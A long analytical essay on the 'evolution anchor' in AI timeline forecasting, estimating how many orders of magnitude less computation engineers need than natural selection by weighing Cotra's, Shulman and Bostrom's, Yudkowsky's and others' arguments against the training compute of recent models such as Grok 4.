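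For two decades, researchers designing enzymes for this reaction had assumed that the active site needed a ring-shaped amino acid to hold the target molecule, and Listov and colleagues had built one into every design. Their final improvement was to replace that amino acid, phenylalanine, with leucine, which made the enzyme ten times more efficient. Changing a single letter of DNA can turn phenylalanine into leucine, so blind mutation could easily have found this improvement.

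This result covers one simple reaction. Earlier researchers had used directed evolution to raise another designed enzyme above the natural median. The result shows that design can greatly reduce the number of laboratory tests, but not that designed enzymes are better than evolved ones.

### Could one number predict the gap?

Christiano found the gap between artefacts and organisms "surprisingly consistent" across domains. If the gap were constant, one could apply it to intelligence without knowing how intelligence works. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed this idea in a debate that followed Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), which criticised the foundation that commissioned Cotra's forecast. He defended her approach as better than the alternatives, but agreed that it was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense".

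He worried most about the constant gap, which he thought had very little evidence behind it, but he sketched a theory that could justify it. Evolution and human designers search in very different ways, but while both are far from the best possible design, a single quantity might describe how much each has achieved. He called it optimisation power, meaning the effective fraction of possible designs that a search has covered. If performance depended mainly on optimisation power, the gap at any given time would be about the same for hearts, cameras and brains, provided both searches had been trying to improve the same thing.

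Suppose that evolution finds the best of 10²⁰ random designs and engineers find the best of a million. If the logarithm of performance follows a bell curve, evolution's design will be about 9.3 standard deviations above the average and the engineers' about 4.8. Evolution's design is then nearly 200 times better in a domain where one standard deviation is half an order of magnitude, but less than 3 times better where it is a tenth of an order of magnitude. The same difference in optimisation power therefore produces the same performance gap in every domain only if designs vary about equally in each, and the physics of flight suggests that they don't.

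Shah also proposed checking whether the gap was similar across domains at earlier dates, such as 1950 or 2000. For the gap to be similar at each date, engineers would have to improve at about the same rate in every domain. By Christiano's own figures, chips appear to have gained about three orders of magnitude in computation per watt between 2000 and the V100. Aircraft improved by little more than one order of magnitude in the 85 years from the Wright Flyer to the 747-400, and most of that came before 1945. Aircraft may be close to a physical limit, where the theory wouldn't apply, but then applying it to intelligence would require knowing in advance how close intelligence is to its own limit.

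The result also depends on which examples are compared. Christiano points out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the natural one is often useless to a patient, so nobody builds it and it never enters the comparison. Nobody understands the liver well enough to try to copy many of its functions. Leaving out such cases makes engineers look better than they are, but the comparison also leaves out radio and space travel, which have no biological counterpart, and this makes engineers look worse.

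AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists 32 problems for a broader study, from jumping to adhesion, and proposes measuring how long engineers take to go from half of evolution's performance to double it. The project's page reports no results yet. Shah also asks why one should compare the size of a brain with the size of a neural network, rather than the computation that goes into training each, and even good results would leave that question open.

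## What discount have forecasters applied to evolution's computation?

Comparisons with hearts or aeroplanes don't give a number that applies to intelligence, so forecasters who start from evolution's computation have had to guess the discount. Their guesses range from zero to 25 orders of magnitude, and some writers think the exercise is pointless.

Shulman and Bostrom arrived at their "5 or 10 or 25" orders of magnitude while assessing a popular argument that, because blind evolution produced intelligence and computers keep getting faster, engineers will soon produce intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. In 2012 they put the speed of the world's fastest computer, Japan's K computer, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and estimated that rerunning evolution in one year would need a computer 15 to 28 orders of magnitude faster. Ordinary computers were improving by one order of magnitude about every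 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would add only about 15.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the discount. At the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, a discount of 25 orders of magnitude leaves three for faster computers to supply, which would take about 20 years at that pace, while a discount of five leaves 23, which would take about 150 years. They had no measurements favouring one value over another.

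### Cotra's discount of zero

Cotra applied no discount to evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her evolution anchor is the hypothesis that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so that training a transformative model (one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) would take about as much computation as evolution did. She gave this hypothesis a weight of only 10 per cent. She gave another 10 per cent to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of her reference points suggest. That leaves a 90 per cent chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, which makes the anchor a soft upper bound.

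She did expect engineers to improve on natural selection, for example by using smaller populations and less noisy tests. Her probability distribution allows for this with a long tail towards smaller amounts of computation and a spread of about five orders of magnitude. But she left its centre at 10⁴¹, partly as an "easy fudge" to compensate for possibly undercounting evolution's computation. She had ignored the precursors of neurons, and for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

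Another reason came from the rest of her forecast. She had already estimated that training a very large neural network on tasks that last about a year would take 10³⁸ FLOP. Lowering the evolution anchor by more than three orders of magnitude would have put it below that estimate, which would be odd for a hypothesis based on methods less efficient than gradient descent.

None of this is evidence that the discount is zero, because the undercounting and the possible improvements may differ in size. Cotra also says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

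Her other reference points imply discounts too, although she didn't calculate them that way:

| Reference point | Weight | Median FLOP | Implied discount (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10²⁸ | 13 |
| Neural network, short tests | 20% | 10³¹ | 10 |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 7.5 |
| Neural network, medium tests | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 6.5 |
| Neural network, long tests | 15% | 10³⁸ | 3 |
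| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 0 |
| More than any of these | 10% | not estimated | below 0 |

The lifetime figure is well above the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human childhood, mainly because Cotra multiplied by about 1,000 to allow for models that learn less efficiently than children. The genome anchor treats the 750 megabytes of the human genome as 750 million parameters to train. With these weights, the middle of her forecast falls at very roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Her overall forecast implies a discount of about six orders of magnitude with 2020 methods, even though she applied none to the evolution anchor.

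### How long must each test last?

The three neural-network estimates differ mainly in how much experience it takes to find out whether a change to the model helped. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length. In the long version, a model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If training takes one year-long test per parameter, and a year is 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

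10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP.

Her formula is more complicated, but this simple version reproduces her median. Tests of about half a minute would reduce it by six or seven orders of magnitude.

Natural selection tested organisms over whole lifetimes, and Cotra thinks some abilities may need tests of similar length. A model that predicts the next word can be corrected at once, but it may take months to find out whether a model is good at learning a profession. Several researchers told her it was plausible that short prediction tasks would account for most of the computation, and that models could then learn longer tasks with little extra computation. She initially thought the longer tasks would account for most of it. If even 1 per cent of tests last a year and the rest last half a minute, the year-long tests take about 10,000 times as much computation as all the others combined.

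She also considered a mixture of test lengths, in which a share q of the tests lasts one second, the same share of the remainder lasts ten seconds, the same share of what is then left lasts a hundred, and so on up to about 32 years. The average test lasts 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody has measured q, and the discount differs by five orders of magnitude between these two values.

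### A lower weight for the anchor

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10 per cent to 3. He argues that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that engineers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into AI systems. His weights for the six anchors still add up to 90 per cent, like Cotra's, so he gave more weight to estimates that require less computation and left a 10 per cent chance that none of the six was right.

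A lower weight isn't the same as a larger discount. Hobbhahn's 3 per cent is his degree of belief that engineers will do no better than evolution, and someone who expects them to need 10³⁸ FLOP could share it with someone who expects 10²⁸. The weight probably explains little of the difference between the two forecasts either. Hobbhahn's best guess for when enough computation would be affordable was 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052, but he also assumed faster algorithmic progress and a smaller model. (Cotra's date no longer seems plausible, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.)

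### Does evolution's figure tell us anything?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole calculation. In one of the essay's imagined conversations, a stranger in 2006 adds up the computation of every brain before modern humans, gets about 10⁴³ operations, and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that the human brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks evolution and AI developers use computation just as differently, and that the comparison seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

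He thinks the computation needed falls as designers learn more about intelligence. Nobody can plot that relationship, and biology gives us only one point on it, which isn't very useful because evolution's methods are quite unlike ours. He expects a large discount, with engineers needing far less computation than evolution used, but he sees no use in applying it to evolution's figure.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, discusses her estimates in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on a huge scale, and he concedes that her framework leaves out important factors, such as how hard it will be to find suitable training data. But he uses her figures only to set rough limits on timelines. Cotra projected that by 2100 a developer could afford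 as much computation as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky would be surprised if nobody had built transformative AI by then, since researchers would also have had 80 years to find better methods. He put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds and found it hard to sympathise with anyone who put it below one-third or above 90 per cent.

The energy analogy doesn't defeat the use of this figure as an upper limit. Nobody has a procedure for turning 20 watts into a mind, so 20 watts isn't an upper limit on what building one would take. The 10⁴¹ FLOP figure is based on a crude procedure, running natural selection again. Yudkowsky also objects that an upper limit is uninformative if the method behind it wouldn't work at any scale, and he doubted that the neural networks of the time would work. That objection has less force against natural selection, which has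 produced human intelligence at least once.

The exact upper limit may also matter less than one would expect. Suppose someone knows only that the requirement lies between 10²³ FLOP and some upper limit, and considers every order of magnitude in between equally likely. If the limit is 10⁴³ FLOP, each tenfold increase in computation has a 5 per cent chance of being the one that suffices. Raising the limit by a factor of 10²⁰, to 10⁶³ FLOP, only halves that chance to 2.5 per cent.

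### Reasons to raise the starting figure

Ahuja and Schmidt collected published criticisms of the anchor and recorded how much each would change it. Most of the criticisms that would change the figure itself would raise it. Only Hobbhahn, among the critics they list, argued that evolution was inefficient, and he didn't say by how much. Estimates of the computation needed to simulate an environment differ too widely to justify adding any definite amount to the figure.

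Jennifer Lin suggests accounting for the range of brain designs that evolution explored by estimating how much computation different methods would need to find a human-like one. Checking every design would give an upper limit, but probably one too high to be useful. Even 100 yes-or-no choices would give about 10³⁰ designs, and testing each for 10²⁴ FLOP, about thirty years of a human brain, would take 10⁵⁴ FLOP. Lin also points out that brains have features that the networks of 2020 mostly lacked, such as connections that rearrange during life. Ahuja and Schmidt didn't try to quantify this.

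Forecasters did give a number for evolution's luck, Ege Erdil's limit of six orders of magnitude. The size of this adjustment depends on how many unlikely steps evolution had to complete. Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* uses Hanson's model, in which intelligence needs N "hard steps", each usually taking far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all in time T is proportional to Tᴺ. If the chance on one planet is 1 in 10²⁰, raising it to roughly even odds takes about 10^(20/N) times as long.

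The adjustment is largest if evolution required only one or two hard steps. With ten hard steps, it is a factor of 100, or 2 orders of magnitude. Hanson considers 3 to 12 steps plausible, which gives 6.7 orders of magnitude for 3 steps and 1.7 for 12. A single hard step would give 20 orders of magnitude, because the chance of completing one step rises only in proportion to the time available.

The adjustment for luck might also be zero. In Hanson's model, on planets where intelligence evolves in time, the hard steps tend to take about equally long, however hard each one is. On Earth, each would have taken hundreds of millions of years, but apes evolved into humans far faster. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, none of them was a hard step, so no adjustment is needed. This argument seems less convincing if perception and control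 of the body make up much of intelligence, since those are far older.

The 1 in 10²⁰ chance comes from Hanson's estimate of how far apart expanding civilisations are, which nobody can check. Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, reports research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may not have been so improbable, which would reduce the adjustment.

### Building a discount from parts

Instead of guessing one number, a forecaster could estimate each source of saving separately. The values below are illustrative, in orders of magnitude.

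| Source of saving | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct selection for cognition | 0.3 | 2.6 | Cognition's correlation with fitness was 0.5, or 0.0025 |
| Smaller populations | 0 | 4 | No saving if progress depended on very rare mutations; the high value is a guess |
| Shorter evaluations | 0.5 | 2 | A test takes a third of a lifetime, or a hundredth |
| Gradients | 0 | 6 | No usable gradient, or one that covers a million heritable differences |
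| Borrowed search | 1 | 4 | Human knowledge replaces nine-tenths of the search, or all but a ten-thousandth |
| Total if one multiplies the factors | 1.8 | 18.6 | |

The low total leaves about 10³⁹ FLOP. The high total leaves about 2.5 × 10²², less than a tenth of the computation that trained GPT-3. GPT-3 already learned by gradient descent from human-written text, and it was far below human-level intelligence. The high total probably counts some savings more than once, although OpenAI might instead have missed a much better method.

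Gradient descent trains one network rather than a population, so an engineer who uses it can't also claim four orders of magnitude in savings from smaller populations. The savings from direct selection also overlap with those from gradients, because both reduce interference from other traits or changes. If the million heritable differences include those that affect immunity or digestion, the factor for gradients already includes part of the savings from direct selection.

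Shorter tests may not save any computation. If a test's random errors average out over time, a test one-hundredth as long has ten times the error, and it takes 100 such tests to restore the original precision. Shorter tests save computation only if much of an animal's lifetime, such as the time it spends asleep, provides no useful information about its ability.

Borrowed search and gradients may save the same work. Suppose producing intelligence takes 100 units of computation, 99 for knowledge and skills and 1 for design choices that have no gradient. If gradients reduced the 99 units to almost nothing, the total would fall by a factor of about 100. Replacing the same 99 units with human-written text would have the same effect. An engineer who used both would still need the last unit, so the combined saving would be a factor of about 100 rather than 10,000.

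Estimates should also separate savings on a rerun of evolution from methods that replace it. In this example, direct selection, smaller populations and shorter evaluations together reduce the computation for a rerun by between 0.8 and 8.6 orders of magnitude. But a rerun also needs a simulated world. If the world takes as much computation as the brains in the high case and ten times as much in the low case, the discount falls to 8.3 orders of magnitude at best and slightly below zero at worst.

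If an engineer instead trains a neural network on human data, it makes more sense to estimate the training run directly than to subtract savings from 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra's estimates for neural networks, 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, correspond to discounts of 10 and 3 orders of magnitude, and already include the effects of gradients and shorter tests. An engineer can choose whichever approach takes less computation, so the two discounts shouldn't be added together. Training a network is better in both the low case, with a discount of 3, and the high case, with a discount of 10. That range is much narrower than 1.8 to 18.6, but it relies on Cotra's guesses about how long the tests must last.

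### What different discounts would leave

The next table shows the computation that would remain after four possible discounts. LineShine is the supercomputer from the first section. The prices come from *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, which cites Cotra's estimate that 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019. The last column adds six orders of magnitude for luck.

| Discount (orders of magnitude) | FLOP left | Time on LineShine | Cost at 2019 prices | FLOP left if luck adds six |
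|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁵ years | $10²⁴ | 10⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 10³⁶ | 14 billion years | $10¹⁹ | 10⁴² |
| 10 | 10³¹ | 140,000 years | $100 trillion | 10³⁷ |
| 15 | 10²⁶ | 17 months | $1 billion | 10³² |

With a discount of 10 orders of magnitude, the computation would cost more at 2019 prices than the world's economic output for that year. A large company could afford it if the discount were 15 orders of magnitude. The full adjustment for luck would more than cancel a discount of 5 orders of magnitude, but only for an engineer who had to repeat evolution's lucky steps.

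A tenfold fall in the price of computation has the same effect on affordability as one more order of magnitude of discount. If two forecasters disagree only about the discount, and by five orders of magnitude, their dates will differ by the time it takes computation to become 100,000 times cheaper. That is about 33 years at the pace Shulman and Bostrom assumed. It would be less if developers also spent more on each training run or found better algorithms.

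## What do the AI systems built so far show about the discount?

Forecasters had to guess the discount because in 2020 nobody had built anything close to human intelligence. Developers have since trained systems that match or beat people on many intellectual tasks, so we can now estimate the discount by comparing the computation used to train them with evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP. The comparison is imperfect because a trained model isn't the same sort of product as an evolved animal, and its developers didn't start from nothing.

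### Subtracting from 10⁴¹

The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10^26.7, so the gap from 10^41 FLOP is 41 − 26.7 = 14.3 orders of magnitude.

Companies rarely publish these figures, and there have probably been larger runs since Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run finishing in late 2026 would use about ten times as much computation as Grok 4's.

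The hardware sets a rough ceiling. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI also estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Nine months is 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds. If the chips achieve a third of their rated speed, the largest sensible run at Colossus 2 is

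1.5 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 2.4 × 10⁷ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

But a single run isn't a fair comparison with the evolution anchor, because the anchor includes every animal that died without descendants, while Grok 4's figure leaves out abandoned designs, small experiments and all the earlier models. Counting everything that AI chips have ever computed would include that work. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. That suggests about 50 million by the end of 2026, with a combined rated speed of 10²³ FLOP/s. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Because growth has been so fast, the total so far equals only about one year of computing at the present rate, or 10³⁰ FLOP at a third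 of the rated speed.

| What is counted | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 17.5 |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 14.3 |
| Nine months on Colossus 2 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 12.6 |
| All AI chips to date | 10³⁰ | 11 |

The last row overstates the size of the search, since chips spend much of their time answering users' questions. The starting estimate is far less certain than any of the figures in these rows. Given Shulman and Bostrom's range for the computation needed to replay the evolution of nervous systems, the gap for Grok 4 could be from 12 to 25 orders of magnitude.

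### What did the computation produce?

These gaps are discounts only to the extent that the systems are comparable to human intelligence. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

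The people in such comparisons are new to each project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so a task that takes them 27 hours may take much less time for someone who already knows the project. The human times are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to the new 27-hour figure gives a range of 12 to 62 hours.

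In mathematics, models have gone beyond what people had managed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks, which covered 175,187 modules and included independently written proof checkers.

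The proof also relied heavily on search that people had already done. It builds on Mathlib, a library in which volunteers have been translating mathematics into Lean since 2017, and Claude had learned mathematics largely from human writing. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work.

Models do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares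 benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the trends imply time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data show and 41 times as long as Google's.

Robots have had trouble with tasks that people find easy. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, but often made mistakes. Even this depended on borrowed search, because the model had learned from images and text on the internet as well as from recordings of robots. The result is early, and the field changes quickly.

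Natural selection has acted on animals' vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but written mathematics is only a few thousand years old. The models are strongest in the areas people have written about most, and weaker at abilities that people have never had to explain to one another. If perception and bodily control make up most of intelligence, the models have so far reproduced the part that took evolution the least computation, and a gap of 14 orders of magnitude overstates the discount for intelligence as a whole.

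### Do models need more data than people?

Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most that much text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as many words.

Yann LeCun, who built the network that read postcodes, objects that words are a small part of what a child takes in. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, compared with about 6 × 10¹³ bytes in V3's training text. But children who are born blind also learn to speak, so visual data can't explain why children learn language from far fewer words than V3.

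Evolved learning rules probably explain much of why a child needs so little text. Developers have mostly supplied more text instead of searching for equally good rules. This works where text is plentiful, but for tasks with little training data, such as controlling a robot's hands, they may have to do some of that search.

### Engineering plus borrowed search

The gap combines the effects of the algorithm, the chip designers' work, decades of research and an enormous amount of human writing, so it doesn't measure how much better gradient descent is than natural selection. Counting all human thought as part of the engineers' compute, at an illustrative 10³⁵ FLOP, would shrink the gap from 14 orders of magnitude to 6.

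We also can't work out from the total how much of the saving came from gradients and how much from human text. Gradients might have saved ten orders of magnitude without any human text, and the text another four, or the split might be the other way round. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is consistent with both, because nobody has trained a system of that ability with only one of the two.

The gap sets a lower bound on the discount for anything that Grok 4 can do. For those abilities, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was enough, and a better method might need less, so the discount is at least 14.3 orders of magnitude if the anchor is right and borrowed search counts as free. The gap sets no bound for abilities that no model has yet, but they would have to be extremely demanding to use up all of it. If matching people at everything took 10,000 times as much computation as Grok 4, about ten orders of magnitude would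 be left.

The two products are also less alike than the comparison implies. Natural selection produced an animal that finds food, repairs its own injuries and raises young, and a model does none of this. But no animal can read a million words in an afternoon or run as thousands of identical copies. Developers never tried to reproduce some of the abilities that evolution's computation went into, and they used part of their own computation to give models knowledge that no genome contains.

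### How Cotra's reference points have fared

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's three factors multiply to 10⁴¹. With Alexander's figure, the gap for Grok 4 would be 18.3 orders of magnitude.

He concludes that the forecast was wrong mainly about how fast developers would approach Cotra's reference points. Cotra measured progress in effective computation, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model. A later report card by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, put the growth at 10.7-fold a year. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

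Alexander found that the highest and lowest reference points roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the estimate based on a human brain and tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The forecast would have been almost the same without the evolution anchor, so its partial success is no evidence for or against that anchor.

Alexander also argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's estimate for a neural network trained on short tests. He reasons that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet still fall short of general intelligence. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's estimate depends on how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a change to its parameters helped. A model can learn from next-word prediction, which gives it immediate feedback, and then complete a task that takes a person a day.

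Developers have also not yet used as much computation as that estimate requires, which at the median was 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods. If algorithms have improved about threefold a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with those methods, a hundredth of the median. The models' progress on day-long tasks seems to me better evidence for the view of the researchers who told Cotra that short tests might account for most of the computation.

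If human-level AI arrived in 2030, we could measure the discount. Five more years of growth from Grok 4, at fivefold a year, would bring the largest training run to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which implies a discount of about 11 orders of magnitude. That figure would still include the savings from everything borrowed from people.

### What would a clean test need?

To find out how much of the gap comes from a better algorithm, engineers would have to train a system without any human text, video or demonstrations. They would also have to design it without using ideas taken from brains, which rules out almost everything they now use, including neural networks. They can't unlearn those ideas, but they could give two searches the same building blocks, so that neither has an advantage from borrowed ideas.

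The engineers should choose the target in advance, and it should be an ability that natural selection is known to have produced. Some jays, for example, hide food in thousands of places and find much of it months later. Without a fixed target, the engineers could declare success at whatever their system turned out to do well. They would also have to count the computation for the simulated world and every failed attempt, because evolution's total includes its failures.

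Even then, nobody knows how much of evolution's computation went into a jay's memory, so there would be no figure to compare with. A more practical experiment would run simulated selection and gradient-based training in the same world until both reached the target, then compare how much computation each used. This would test whether a different algorithm needs less computation than evolution, but not the rest of the discount. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would show whether selection's disadvantage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as theory predicts when nearly all of them matter.

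Nobody has done this for anything like general intelligence, but several recent projects meet some of the conditions. In *Kinetix* (2025), Matthews and colleagues trained an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated puzzles in a simulated two-dimensional world. The goal was always to make a green shape touch a blue one without the green shape touching anything red. The agent saw no human play, yet it could solve some unfamiliar puzzles designed by people. With further training, it also solved some on which an agent trained from scratch failed completely. But people had designed the physics, the goal and the network, and the agent's skill is much narrower than a jay's.

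*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the learning rule itself, which is closer to what natural selection did. Many agents learned to play games using a shared rule, and the search adjusted the rule to make them learn better. It used a gradient calculated through the agents' own learning, which engineers usually lack for choices of this kind. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, the resulting rule beat those that people had designed, and it also worked on games not used in the search. However, people had designed both the games and the kind of network that the rule trained.

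Projects that start with a language model are a less clean test, even when their developers describe them as using no data. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own programming puzzles and learn from solving them, with a computer checking the answers. The model matched or beat similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. But like R1-Zero, the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

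Ineffable Intelligence plans to do without pretraining, which would remove the help from human data. If such a system reached Grok 4's general level after 10³⁰ FLOP, human data would account for about 3.3 orders of magnitude of the discount. The other 11 would come from everything else, including whatever the system's designers had learned from other people's research.
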